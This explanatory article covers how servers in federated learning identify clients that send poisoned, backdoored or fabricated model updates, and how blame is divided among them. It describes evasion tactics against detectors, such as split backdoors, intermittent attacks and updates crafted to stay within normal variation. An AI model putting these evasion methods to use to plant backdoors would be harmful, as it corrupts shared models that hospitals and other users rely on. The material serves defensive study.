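# Identifying colluding clients behind poisoned or fake updates in federated learning

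## The task of naming the clients behind a poisoned model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only an update, which is the change that this training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The server combines the updates into a shared model and sends it back to the clients. Google trains parts of its Gboard phone keyboard this way, and researchers have proposed doing the same for hospital records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

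Since the data never leaves the clients, the server cannot inspect what a client trained on or be sure that it trained at all. A client can therefore send an update that damages the shared model, or a fake update without doing any training. Clients that coordinate such updates are colluders. Attribution is the task of naming the set of clients responsible for a harmful or fake result.

### One round of training

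Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a training round into five steps. The server selects some clients, sends them the current model, and waits while each computes an update on its own data. It then aggregates the updates and applies the aggregate to the model. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, write the outcome as

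w(t+1) = w(t) + a × Agg(g1, ..., gn)

where w(t) stands for the model's parameters in round t, g1 to gn are the clients' updates, a is the learning rate (the size of the step) and Agg is the aggregation rule. In the simplest scheme Agg is the average. Take a toy model with a single parameter that stands at 1.0, five clients and a = 1:

- Updates of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.2, and the parameter moves to 1.2.
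- If the fifth client sends −1.8 instead, the average is −0.2, and the parameter falls to 0.8.

One client in five has reversed the direction of training. Real models have tens of thousands to many billions of parameters, and Avent and colleagues estimate that training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. A fault in the finished model is therefore the sum of many small updates, most of them from honest clients.

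### Kinds of cheating

In data poisoning, a client corrupts its training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then follows the training procedure. In model poisoning, it alters the update itself and can send any values. (Usage varies, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also classes altered parameters as data poisoning.) Because corrupted data changes the update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. The distinction still matters for attribution. Repeating a client's computation can in principle expose a tampered update, but it would not expose mislabelled images, because the client computed its update from them correctly.

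Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack changes only its answers to inputs the attacker chooses. Many targeted attacks install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input carries a chosen trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars so that the model labels any green car with that mark as a bird. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as the colour of the car, in which case the attacker doesn't need to alter any inputs after training. Falling test accuracy can reveal an untargeted attack during training, but a backdoor may stay unnoticed until someone encounters the trigger in the deployed model, perhaps months after the clients responsible have left.

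Fabricated updates serve another purpose, which is to get pay, credit or the finished model without doing the training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the notion of a free-rider, a client that constructs updates without any local data to collect such rewards. According to *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026), the usual forgeries are zeros, random noise and resent old updates. None of these has to do visible harm. An update of zeros only dilutes the average, so a search that starts from damage to the model will miss it.

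The temptation to fake updates grows as honest training becomes more expensive. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet. Anyone with at least eight high-end Nvidia processors could join and earn rewards for the computing they contributed. This was not strictly federated learning, because participants drew on a shared pool of text, but the organisers faced the same problem. They assigned each participant a portion of the text and gave a negative score to any whose update improved the model more on random text than on the assigned portion, partly to discourage copying.

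Coordination makes attribution harder. Colluders can split a backdoor into parts so that each contribution looks benign and only the combination does damage, as *Power to the Clients* (2025) explains. They can also alternate between honest and malicious rounds to build up a good record. Avent and colleagues distinguish collusion within one round from collusion in which earlier participants set up the attack for later ones. In a Sybil attack, which Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, one attacker or a small group creates many clients. Attribution has to name all of those clients, and even a complete list does not identify who runs them.

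### Why the culprits are hard to see

Honest clients disagree with one another because their data differs. Data is independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples are random draws from the same pool, and federated data almost never is. Avent and colleagues classify the ways data can be non-IID. Some clients hold labels that others lack (kangaroos appear in pictures from Australia and from zoos). People write the same word in different handwriting or attach different labels to the same sentence, and some clients have far more data than others. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) notes that hospitals may use different makes of scanner, and that a first-year resident may label images at one hospital while several experienced colleagues label them by consensus at another.

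Differences in clients' data show up in their updates, so an honest client with rare data can look like an attacker, and two honest clients with similar data can look like colluders. Attackers can also hide within this variation. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that malicious updates can have plausible values, distances and directions and still degrade the model. Experiments may understate the difficulty because, as Avent and colleagues observed, most simulated only one kind of non-IID data, by dividing an existing data set according to its labels.

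The server may not have access to individual updates. An update can leak information about the data behind it, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients with updates of 0.2 and 0.1 share the number 7, they send 7.2 and −6.9. Neither number alone reveals the client's update, but the two still add up to 0.3. In the toy example, a server under secure aggregation would learn only that the five updates add up to −1.0. This total could come from one client that sends −1.8 while the other four are honest, or from two colluders that send −0.8 each while clients one to three are honest. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method that tests overlapping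 groups of clients, therefore treats privacy and the ability to identify malicious clients as a trade-off.

How much a server can learn about a client over time depends on the setting. In cross-silo training, the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks, and Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say there are usually no more than a hundred. The server knows each by name and sees most of them in every round, so it can build up a history. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other devices. Avent and colleagues give populations of up to ten billion, from which the server draws perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round. A device will probably take part only once, and the server keeps no identifiers for the devices, so there may be no lasting name to attach an accusation to. One bad phone among thousands matters little, though, compared with one bad hospital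 among ten, which supplies a tenth of the average.

### Limiting the harm is a different task

Much of the work on defence tries to limit the effect of malicious updates without identifying who sent them. It replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the toy example with one attacker, the median of −1.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.2, and training continues normally.

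Neither rule identifies the malicious clients. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end discards −1.8, but it also discards the honest 0.3, and it would discard two honest values in a round with no attacker. Colluders can also send more bad values than the trim removes. If two of them send −0.8 each, one of these values remains, the trimmed mean is about −0.17, and the parameter moves the wrong way again.

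Naming the colluding clients is useful for three reasons. First, the server can exclude them from later rounds instead of fending off the same attack every time. Second, it can repair the model by retraining without their updates, rather than having to choose between discarding the whole model and keeping one that may be poisoned. Third, named clients can be held liable. The medical paper on the double black box describes a hypothetical hospital whose poor data leads a shared model to learn false associations and several patients to receive the wrong treatment. If nobody can trace the error, it may be impossible to hold that hospital responsible or to deter others. *Towards Node Liability in Federated Learning* (2021) aims to identify participants that inject wrong information through malfunction as well as through bad intent. A client with a broken scanner and a saboteur may both need to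 be excluded, but they should hardly receive the same penalty.

### How many answers there are

Xhemrishi and colleagues represent the n clients as a row of digits, d = (d1, ..., dn), where 1 means a client is malicious and 0 means it is not. The server does not know d and has to infer it from whatever it can observe. In the toy example with two colluders, the right answer is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). An attribution method estimates d from updates, sums of updates, test results or recomputed work.

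The number of possible sets of colluders grows very fast with the number of clients. With 15 clients of which at most 5 collude, there is one set with no colluders, 15 with one, 105 with two, 455 with three, 1,365 with four and 3,003 with five, for a total of 4,944. A server could check them all if each check were quick, but not if each required training the model from scratch. With 100 clients and exactly 20 colluders, there are about 5.4 × 10^20 sets, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 17,000 years.

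Scoring each client separately and flagging those past a threshold is manageable, since a hundred clients need only a hundred scores. But this works only if each colluder leaves its own trace, and a group can avoid that by splitting a backdoor into parts that look harmless individually.

### Two errors and their denominators

The false accusation rate is the share of honest clients that a method names as colluders, and the miss rate is the share of colluders that it fails to name. A server that lowers its threshold for suspicion will catch more colluders but also accuse more honest clients, so either rate means little without the other.

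Papers divide false accusations and misses by different totals, so their published figures need care. In FedGT, Xhemrishi and colleagues divide both errors by the number of all clients. Jia and colleagues, whose method FLForensics traces a failure of the deployed model back to clients, divide false accusations by the number of honest clients and misses by the number of malicious ones, which matches the definitions of the two rates. If 5 of 15 clients collude and a method names 4 of them and 1 honest client, both errors are 1/15, or 6.7%, under FedGT's calculation. Under FLForensics's, the false accusation rate is 1/10, or 10%, and the miss rate is 1/5, or 20%. A method that accused all 15 clients would have a false accusation figure of 67% under FedGT's calculation and 100% under FLForensics's. Multiplying a FedGT figure by the number of all clients, then dividing by the number of honest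 clients for false accusations or colluders for misses, converts it to the FLForensics rate.

Accuracy, the share of clients that a method classifies correctly, is a poor substitute for either rate. If 20 of 100 clients collude, a method that never names anyone is 80% accurate.

### Three grades of evidence

Two methods with the same error rates can offer very different grounds for accusing a client. The weakest is statistical suspicion, which arises when a client's updates look unlike the others' or when several clients' updates look too much alike. This may be enough to justify leaving an update out of one round, where a mistake does little harm. But non-IID data can innocently explain almost any such pattern, and a client that loses its pay or its place would be right to point this out.

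Evidence of causal contribution links a client to the harm itself. The server retrains the model without the client's updates and checks whether the fault disappears, or it uses stored updates to estimate how far each client pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This evidence is more useful for repairing the model because it identifies the updates that contributed to the fault. It does not establish intent, because an honest client with faulty labels can contribute as much to a misclassification as a malicious one. The accused client also has to trust the server's records and calculations.

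The strongest grade is proof that a third party can check without trusting either side. One way to provide it is to have each client publish a hash of its update, called a commitment, so that it cannot change or deny the update later. If an outsider then repeats the prescribed computation on the same inputs and gets a different update, the client departed from the procedure, whatever its data looked like. Avent and colleagues discuss two other ways for a party to show that it did its part faithfully. Zero-knowledge proofs establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and trusted execution environments are sealed areas of a processor that can attest which program they ran.

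Such proof is the natural standard for fines and withheld payments, but it can only show that a client departed from the training procedure. A client that correctly computes its update from mislabelled images passes the check. An accusation of data poisoning therefore usually has to rest on suspicion or causal contribution, unless someone can also examine the data.

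## Finding colluders by comparing their updates

A simple way to look for a malicious client is to check whether its update lies unusually far from the others. Colluders can pass this check by keeping each contribution small, so several detection methods compare clients with one another and look for signs of coordination.

### Why testing clients one at a time fails

Suppose 100 clients train a model with a single parameter. Honest updates follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. Twenty of the clients collude, and each sends −1.

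No colluder's update is unusual on its own. About 16% of honest updates fall below −1, so roughly 13 of the 80 honest clients have lower values than any colluder. A test that flags every client more than two standard deviations from the mean would miss all 20 colluders and flag about four honest clients.

The effect on the model is still large. The honest updates roughly cancel out, so the colluders' total contribution of −20 moves the average to about −0.2. If all 100 clients were honest, the average would vary by chance with a spread of only 1/√100, or 0.1. The colluders move it twice that far, and they can push in the same direction every round, whereas chance errors partly cancel over time.

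The server can spot colluders by comparing clients' updates in pairs. Suppose the model has 10,000 parameters, honest clients vary independently in each of them, and every colluder sends −1 for all of them. Each value in a colluder's update is normal, and the update's overall length matches that of an honest one. But cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is exactly 1 between any two colluders, while between two honest clients it would rarely fall outside ±0.03.

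Real cases are less clear-cut. Colluders can avoid sending exact copies, and honest clients are never fully independent because they all learn the same task from the same starting model.

### Forms of coordination

The example shows the first form of coordination, a small shift that all colluders share. In the "A little is enough" attack, malicious clients solve an optimisation problem to choose harmful updates that stay within normal variation.

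In the second form, the split backdoor, each colluder trains the model on a different part of the trigger, so their updates may resemble each other less than if they all carried out the same attack.

In the third form, colluders attack only some of the time. Either the whole group behaves honestly in some rounds, or different members attack in different rounds. Jia and colleagues measured how much pausing weakens an attack. When malicious clients attacked in every round, their backdoor worked on 68% of the inputs that carried the trigger. It still worked on 73% when they attacked in one round out of five, and fell to 12% only when they attacked in one out of ten. A server that evaluates clients on a few recent rounds can therefore end up evaluating colluders on their honest rounds. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, ignore a flagged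 client's update for that round but let the client back in afterwards, partly because permanent removal would expel an honest client after a single false alarm.

### Similarity as the clue

FoolsGold (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) is an early method that looks for colluders by the similarity of their updates. The server measures the cosine similarity between clients' update histories and gives less weight in the average to clients that are too much alike. The clients with the lowest weights are the suspects. The method relies on the assumption that colluders pursuing one goal resemble each other more than honest clients do, so in principle it should work even when colluders outnumber honest clients.

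Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues note in *SHERPA* that the method may not recognise attackers who join partway through training, because it relies on history and the server has no record of them yet.

Ranjan et al. (2022), in *Leveraging Spanning Tree to Detect Colluding Attackers in Federated Learning*, turned the search for similar clients into a problem about graphs. Ranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Learning against Overwhelming Collusive Attackers*, developed the idea further. The server computes the correlation between every pair of updates and draws a graph in which each client is a point and each correlation is the weight of the line between two points. The method assumes that these weights follow a fixed order:

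r(attacker, honest) < r(honest, honest) < r(attacker, attacker)

where r is the correlation between two clients' updates. The server then takes three steps:

1. It builds a maximum spanning tree, which connects all the clients using the heaviest lines that do not form a loop.
2. It cuts the lightest line in the tree, which leaves two groups.
3. It names the group with the higher average correlation as the attackers.

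For example, say three of six clients collude, and the correlation is 0.9 between two colluders, 0.5 between two honest clients and 0.1 between a colluder and an honest client. The tree then has two lines joining the colluders, two joining the honest clients, and one of weight 0.1 connecting the groups. Cutting that last line separates the groups, and the average of 0.9 marks the colluders. Ranjan and colleagues prove that the method identifies exactly the colluding clients whenever the assumed order holds for every pair. In their own data some pairs broke this order, but it held often enough for the method to work.

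A variant goes through the clients one at a time and drops any client whose absence raises the average correlation among the rest. It then labels as colluders whichever group, dropped or remaining, has the higher average correlation.

Ranjan and colleagues tested both graph methods with 50 clients on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The attackers swapped two labels in their training data, such as 0 and 1. When 70% of the clients were attackers, the model misclassified 96% of the targeted digits with plain averaging, 0% with either graph method, and 100% with FoolsGold. On MNIST, FoolsGold found all the attackers only when they made up between 15% and 35% of the clients. Ranjan and colleagues attribute its poor results to its tendency to exclude honest clients, which strengthens the remaining attackers.

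These results give little evidence, however, about how often the methods flag honest clients. Ranjan and colleagues report the first round by which a method had identified all the attackers (from round 2 to round 29), but not the share of honest clients it flagged along the way. All their attackers also swapped the same two labels, which favors methods that look for correlation. The spanning-tree method always cuts the tree in two and flags one part, so it will flag some clients even if all of them are honest. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a lone attacker may escape detection because there is no other attacker's update for its own to resemble.

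### Sorting clients into clusters

Many defences use clustering algorithms to group similar updates, and the server then has to decide which group is malicious. FLAME, a defence from 2022, clusters updates by cosine distance. According to *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), FLAME treats the smallest cluster as malicious, which makes sense only if most clients are honest.

*STAR-FL* (2026) identifies colluders by how similar the updates within a cluster are, regardless of the cluster's size. It uses only the last layer of the model, which takes less computation to analyse and still reflects the differences between honest and malicious clients. Principal component analysis, a technique that summarises many numbers by the few combinations that vary most, makes the updates easier to separate. The server then computes the average cosine similarity within each cluster and flags the cluster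 with the higher average as malicious. Like FoolsGold, this assumes that colluders' updates are more alike than honest ones, but it compares groups instead of individual clients.

SHERPA compares which parts of an input influence each client's model, using a technique called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). For an image of a digit, SHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes to the answer "3", the answer "7" and so on. Sandeepa and colleagues give two reasons for not comparing the models' parameters. Models with quite different parameters can make the same predictions, so an honest client may look distant from the others. An attacker can also alter only the last layer of a model, so a poisoned model may look close to an honest one.

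The server runs SHAP on every client's model with the same sample inputs and clusters the resulting explanations. The pixels that support "7" should be similar across honest models. If a client has swapped the labels 1 and 7, its explanation for "1" will fall into the cluster for "7". The server gives the client a suspicion point for each such mismatch and excludes clients whose score reaches the average. In one demonstration, three of ten clients had swapped these two labels, and their explanations fell into the clusters of the original digits.

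The server can therefore tell an accused client which labels appear to be wrong, not just that its update looks odd. The threshold is harder to defend. Some client always scores at or above the average, so the published rule excludes at least one client in every round, even when no one has cheated.

Sandeepa and colleagues report a detection accuracy of up to 98% with 80% of the clients poisoned. At 98%, a group of 100 clients would have two errors. The false accusation rate would be 10% (2 of the 20 honest clients) if both errors were honest clients flagged as attackers, and zero if both were missed attackers.

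### Consistency across rounds

FLDetector (2022) predicts each client's next update from earlier models and that client's past updates, and flags clients whose actual updates differ from the prediction over several rounds. An honest client follows the training procedure on the same data each time, so its updates should change predictably, while a fabricated update need not fit that pattern. The server needs a history of individual updates to make these predictions.

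Jia and colleagues conclude that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect data poisoning, because those clients do follow the procedure.

FLDetector was tested against three attacks, with 20% of the clients malicious. In the scaling attack, clients train a backdoor into their updates and may then enlarge them. The second attack was "A little is enough". In the third, the edge attack, clients attach false labels to rare inputs unlike the ordinary training data. Each table cell gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the false accusation rate and the miss rate.

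| Data set | Scaling | A little is enough | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.960 (3.8%, 5%) | 0.000 (100%, 100%) | 0.160 (80%, 100%) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.870 (13.8%, 10%) | 0.000 (100%, 100%) | 0.390 (56.3%, 80%) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.400 (53.8%, 85%) | 0.000 (100%, 100%) | 0.160 (80%, 100%) |
| ImageNet-Fruits (photographs) | 0.475 (43.8%, 87.5%) | 0.075 (90.6%, 100%) | 0.750 (28.1%, 25%) |
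| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 0.020 (97.5%, 100%) | 0.010 (98.8%, 100%) | 0.080 (90%, 100%) |

FLDetector scored above 0.800, the score of a method that never flags anyone, in only two of the fifteen tests. On MNIST it did well against the scaling attack, flagging 3 of 80 honest clients and missing 1 of 20 colluders. Against the "A little is enough" attack, it flagged every honest client and missed every colluder.

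An accuracy of 0.000 means that FLDetector separated the two groups perfectly but labeled the colluders honest and the honest clients malicious. Perhaps the colluders' calculated updates were more regular, and so easier to predict, than honest updates from varied data. The server can't solve this by swapping the labels, because the original labels were nearly all correct under the scaling attack, and the type of attack isn't known in advance.

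The strength of the attack also matters. Jia and colleagues set the scaling factor to 1, so the malicious clients did not enlarge their updates. In effect, these clients only poisoned their data and otherwise followed the procedure, which makes the good result on MNIST more surprising than the poor one on CIFAR-10. Dou and colleagues also tested FLDetector against a scaling attack on CIFAR-10, with 30% malicious clients, and measured an accuracy of 1.00, compared with the 0.40 that Jia and colleagues found. A larger scaling factor would explain much of the gap, since enlarged updates are easier to detect.

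### Error rates in recent tests

Dou and colleagues compared their own detector, SafeFL, with seven others. SafeFL judges clients by how well their models perform on artificial test data, which the server creates without seeing any client's data. It does so in three stages:

1. For the first 25 to 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, averages only the largest cluster and keeps a record of the resulting shared models.
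2. It creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them reproduces the recorded changes in the shared model.
3. In later rounds it measures the loss (the size of the errors) of each client's model on these examples. One version, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and flags every client outside the largest cluster.

Both clustering steps assume that honest clients form the largest group. The other version, SafeFL-ML, flags every client whose loss is above the median.

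In the tests below that included an attack, 30% of the clients were malicious, and the attacker knew every client's update and the server's aggregation rule. FLTrust, one of the detectors, gives the server a small clean data set and flags clients whose updates point away from the server's own update. The ranges cover five image data sets.

| Detector | Honest clients flagged with no attack | Accuracy, split backdoor | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
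|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 35–44% | 82–90% | 70–80% |
| FLDetector | 32–48% | 79–91% | 75–85% |
| FLTrust | 11–25% | 78–81% | 70–79% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0–2% | 98–100% | 94–97% |

The other four detectors flagged between 0 and 26% of honest clients when there was no attack. Their accuracy ranged from 75% to 100% against the split backdoor and from 67% to 95% against the adaptive attack. Flagging no clients would have been 70% accurate in both cases, so an accuracy of 75% is a small gain.

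The first column matters most to an honest client. FLDetector and FLAME flagged a third to nearly half of the clients in an average round when nobody was cheating. A training project that used either to withhold pay would regularly penalise honest clients.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the published results. The columns for false positives and false negatives agree with the stated accuracy only if their headings have been swapped. If so, SafeFL-CL had a false accusation rate of up to 9% and a miss rate of up to 10%. Dou and colleagues also report accuracy between 87% and 100% for SafeFL-ML, which is harder to explain. A rule that flags every client above the median flags about half of them, so with 30% attackers it can be at most about 80% accurate.

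All these rates are averages over rounds, and how much they matter for a lasting accusation depends on which honest clients are wrongly flagged. SafeFL-CL had its highest false accusation rate, 9%, under the adaptive attack on handwriting data from 300 clients over 1,000 rounds. If the errors had fallen on honest clients at random, each would have been flagged in about 90 rounds and the attackers in nearly all of them, so counting flags would separate the two groups. But counting would make the false accusations look stronger if the same 19 honest clients were flagged every time because their handwriting was unusual.

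### Working without an honest majority

Most of these detectors rely on honest clients being in the majority. *FedUP* (2025), which covers both detection and repair, warns that existing detectors become ineffective when malicious clients outnumber honest ones. If updates fall into clusters of 60 and 40 clients, the updates themselves don't show which cluster is honest. A server that trusts the larger cluster will accept the attackers' updates whenever attackers are the majority.

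FoolsGold, the spanning-tree method and *STAR-FL* instead assume that the more similar group is malicious. *ASMR* (2025) does nearly the opposite, treating closeness in direction as mutual support. It assumes that malicious clients do not share knowledge, so even a majority of them would not support one another. Colluders who send similar updates break that assumption and could support one another.

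FLTrust relies on its clean data set instead. Wang and colleagues object that collecting such data goes against the purpose of federated learning. Sandeepa and colleagues point out that the data set may differ from the clients' data or may itself be poisoned.

MUDGUARD, Wang and colleagues' system, separates clients into groups without deciding which group is malicious. Each client reduces its update to a list of plus and minus signs and splits the list into encrypted shares for several servers, so that no single server can read it. The servers jointly calculate how similar each client is to every other, then cluster clients with similar patterns of similarity. They average each cluster's updates separately and send the result only to that cluster's members. If the clustering is right, honest clients receive a model free of the attackers' updates, even when attackers outnumber them.

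According to Wang and colleagues, accuracy stayed on average within about 0.8 percentage points of ordinary training without an attack, and targeted attacks succeeded 0 to 5% of the time. But in one test on CIFAR-10, a round with this protection took 48 seconds and used 5,909 megabytes of communication, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning.

Wang and colleagues prove that, if updates follow a normal distribution, a suitable distance threshold keeps attackers out of honest clusters. The proof does not guarantee that all honest clients end up together. A client with unusual data may be left outside every cluster, and in practice an honest client can also be grouped with the attackers.

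MUDGUARD limits harm but does not identify who caused it. If it sorts five clients into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, the server can tell that the groups differ but not which of them cheated. Identifying the cheaters would require outside evidence, such as an input with a trigger that only one cluster's model misclassifies. Other methods can have the same gap, because some honest and dishonest groups provably cannot be told apart, as discussed under the risk of accusing honest clients.

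### Honest clients that resemble colluders

Methods that treat similarity as suspicious can flag honest clients that have similar data. Suppose two of six honest hospitals use the same make of scanner and treat similar patients. Their updates correlate at 0.9, the other four hospitals' updates correlate at 0.5 with one another, and every mixed pair correlates at 0.3. The spanning-tree method assumes this same order for two colluders and four honest clients. The server therefore cuts the line of weight 0.3, finds that the two similar hospitals have the higher average correlation, and labels them as attackers.

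More data would not necessarily correct the mistake. The two hospitals will keep sending similar updates as long as they have similar patients, so the apparent evidence against them may grow stronger under methods that rely on history, such as FoolsGold.

Whether an experiment reveals this problem depends on how it distributes data among clients. Ranjan and colleagues drew each client's mix of labels at random, so several honest clients were unlikely to share the same unusual mix. Dou and colleagues divided the clients into as many groups as there were labels and sent half the examples of each label to one group. On CIFAR-10, this produces ten groups of ten clients, and about half the images in each group have the same label. Honest clients in the same group are therefore likely to send similar updates. That similarity may partly explain why FLAME and FLDetector flagged so many honest clients,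 although Dou and colleagues did not test this.

Attackers can evade detection by making their updates less alike, for instance by splitting a backdoor among themselves. A strict similarity threshold misses them, and a looser one wrongly flags more honest clients with related data.

### How realistic collusion is

Experiments often assume that a fifth or more of the clients collude, and Sandeepa and colleagues assume as many as 80%. This can seem far-fetched when the clients are institutions. In a consortium of ten hospitals, 20% would mean two hospitals agreeing to sabotage a model they both intend to use, even though they know their partners, have signed contracts with them and would leave records of the plan.

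But clients can collude even when the institutions they belong to do not. An intruder who breaks into two hospitals' systems, for example, can coordinate their updates without either hospital knowing. Jia et al. and Dou et al. both allow for a single attacker who controls all the malicious clients. These may be compromised clients, which are genuine participants whose systems the attacker has taken over, or fake clients, which the attacker has added.

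An attacker can add fake clients without breaking into real ones, but the number needed grows with the number of honest clients. Jia and colleagues tested only cases with at least 10% malicious clients, because smaller shares did not produce effective attacks. Reaching 10% takes one fake client for every nine honest ones, so an attacker would have to add one fake client to a group of nine hospitals, or about 111,000 to a group of a million phones.

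A fake client tends to be harder to create among known institutions than among phones. A fake hospital needs an identity that will convince its partners, while a fake phone may need only an account and some software, depending on what the server checks before admitting it. Where taking part requires expensive hardware, as in the training of Covenant-72B, even a few convincing fakes could be expensive. Creating many fakes is therefore most plausible in open systems that are easy and inexpensive to join. In a small group of known institutions, an attacker is more likely to compromise an existing member.

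Fake clients that an attacker trains on one pool of data tend to send similar updates, whereas compromised clients have their own genuine data, so their updates vary much as honest ones do. Excluding a fake client does the model no harm, but excluding a compromised hospital removes real patients' data from the training, so its partners may prefer to help it secure its systems and then let it return.

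## Dividing the blame for a joint effect

Similar updates can show that clients acted together, but not that they caused the fault. To test whether they did, a server can estimate what the model would have been like if certain clients had never taken part.

Most methods for dividing blame among clients come from contribution evaluation, which scores clients so that a project can divide its rewards fairly. These methods need a function v that assigns a number to any set S of clients, called a coalition. For dividing rewards, v(S) is usually the accuracy of a model trained only by the clients in S. For dividing blame, v(S) can instead measure the harm, such as the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoor works.

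Suppose 5 of 15 clients collude to plant a backdoor, and any 3 of them are enough to succeed. Then v(S) is 1 if S includes at least 3 colluders and 0 otherwise. All 15 clients trained the real model, so its value is 1.

### Removing one client or a whole group

Leave-one-out is the simplest test. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, write it as

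LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

where N is the set of all clients. If the server removes one colluder from the example, the other four still plant the backdoor, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Every colluder scores zero, and so does every honest client. A single spare member is enough to hide the whole group from this test.

Now suppose all five colluders are needed, perhaps because each plants an essential part of a split backdoor. Removing any one of them makes the backdoor fail, so each scores 1. Leave-one-out now identifies exactly the right clients, but it gives each full blame. The scores add up to 5 for a single backdoor, so they can't be used as shares of a fine.

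Removing several clients at once can reveal their joint effect even when the attack has more colluders than it needs. In the original case, where three of the five colluders are enough, the backdoor disappears when the server removes any three of them. But it also disappears when the server removes three colluders and two honest clients. Of the 3,003 possible groups of five clients, 501 contain at least three colluders. Removing any of these 501 groups would eliminate the backdoor, but only one of them consists entirely of colluders.

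The server can leave out bystanders by looking for the smallest repairing set, which is the smallest group of clients whose removal eliminates the fault. Here, any three of the five colluders form such a set, so there are ten possibilities. Expelling one set repairs the model but leaves two colluders, who need only one recruit to try again.

All ten trios together reveal the group, since each colluder appears in six of them and no honest client appears in any. To find all ten, the server would have to test every client, pair and trio, which means retraining 575 models. This works only because the colluders are interchangeable. If a backdoor needs client A together with either B or C, the smallest repair is to remove A, so the search does not identify B or C.

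### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, averages a client's effect over every coalition it could join:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not include client i, |S| is the number of clients in S, and n is the total number of clients. We can get the same value by adding the clients one at a time, recording how much v changes when client i is added, and averaging this change over all possible orders.

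In the example, the backdoor starts to work when the third colluder joins. Each of the five colluders is equally likely to be third, so each has a Shapley value of 1/5. An honest client never changes the outcome, so its value is 0. The formula gives the same answer. Honest clients can be left out, so n is 5. A colluder makes the difference when it joins exactly two of the other four. There are six such pairs, each with a weight of 2! × 2! / 5! = 1/30, so the colluder's value is 6/30 = 1/5.

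When all five colluders are needed, only the last to arrive changes the outcome, and each again gets 1/5. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) list three properties that make the Shapley value attractive: the scores add up to the total, a client that never has an effect gets zero, and clients with equal effects get equal scores. The Shapley value is the only rule that combines these three with a fourth property, linearity, which they consider less relevant to federated learning because clients' updates interact.

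Since the shares have a fixed total, they shrink as the group grows. Fifty interchangeable colluders would get 1/50 each, so an attacker can lower each colluder's score by creating more fake clients. Pejo and colleagues simulated only five clients, partly because most contribution scores approach zero when there are many participants. In a real model, an honest client's share of the harm should be negative rather than exactly zero, because its updates tend to dilute a backdoor.

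### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* assigns each participant a degree of responsibility without dividing a fixed total among them. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that participant alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

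In the backdoor example, the server would have to remove two colluders before any of the remaining three became essential. Each colluder therefore has a degree of 1/3, which rises to 1 if all five are needed. The degrees add up to 5/3 in the first case and 5 in the second. Each degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on that client, so a high degree for one client does not lower another's.

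The table shows each colluder's scores for three versions of the example. An honest client scores 0 on all three measures.

| Colluders needed | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Remove 5 (1 way) |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 | Remove 3 (10 ways) |
| All 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | Remove 1 (5 ways) |

The degree of responsibility also differs between colluding clients whose contributions are unequal. If a backdoor requires client A and at least one of B and C, A has a degree of 1, and B and C have 1/2 each. The Shapley values for A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

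The measure seems to fit ordinary judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a triangle-counting game and asked people how responsible each member was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the answers better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without a given member.

### The cost of exact answers

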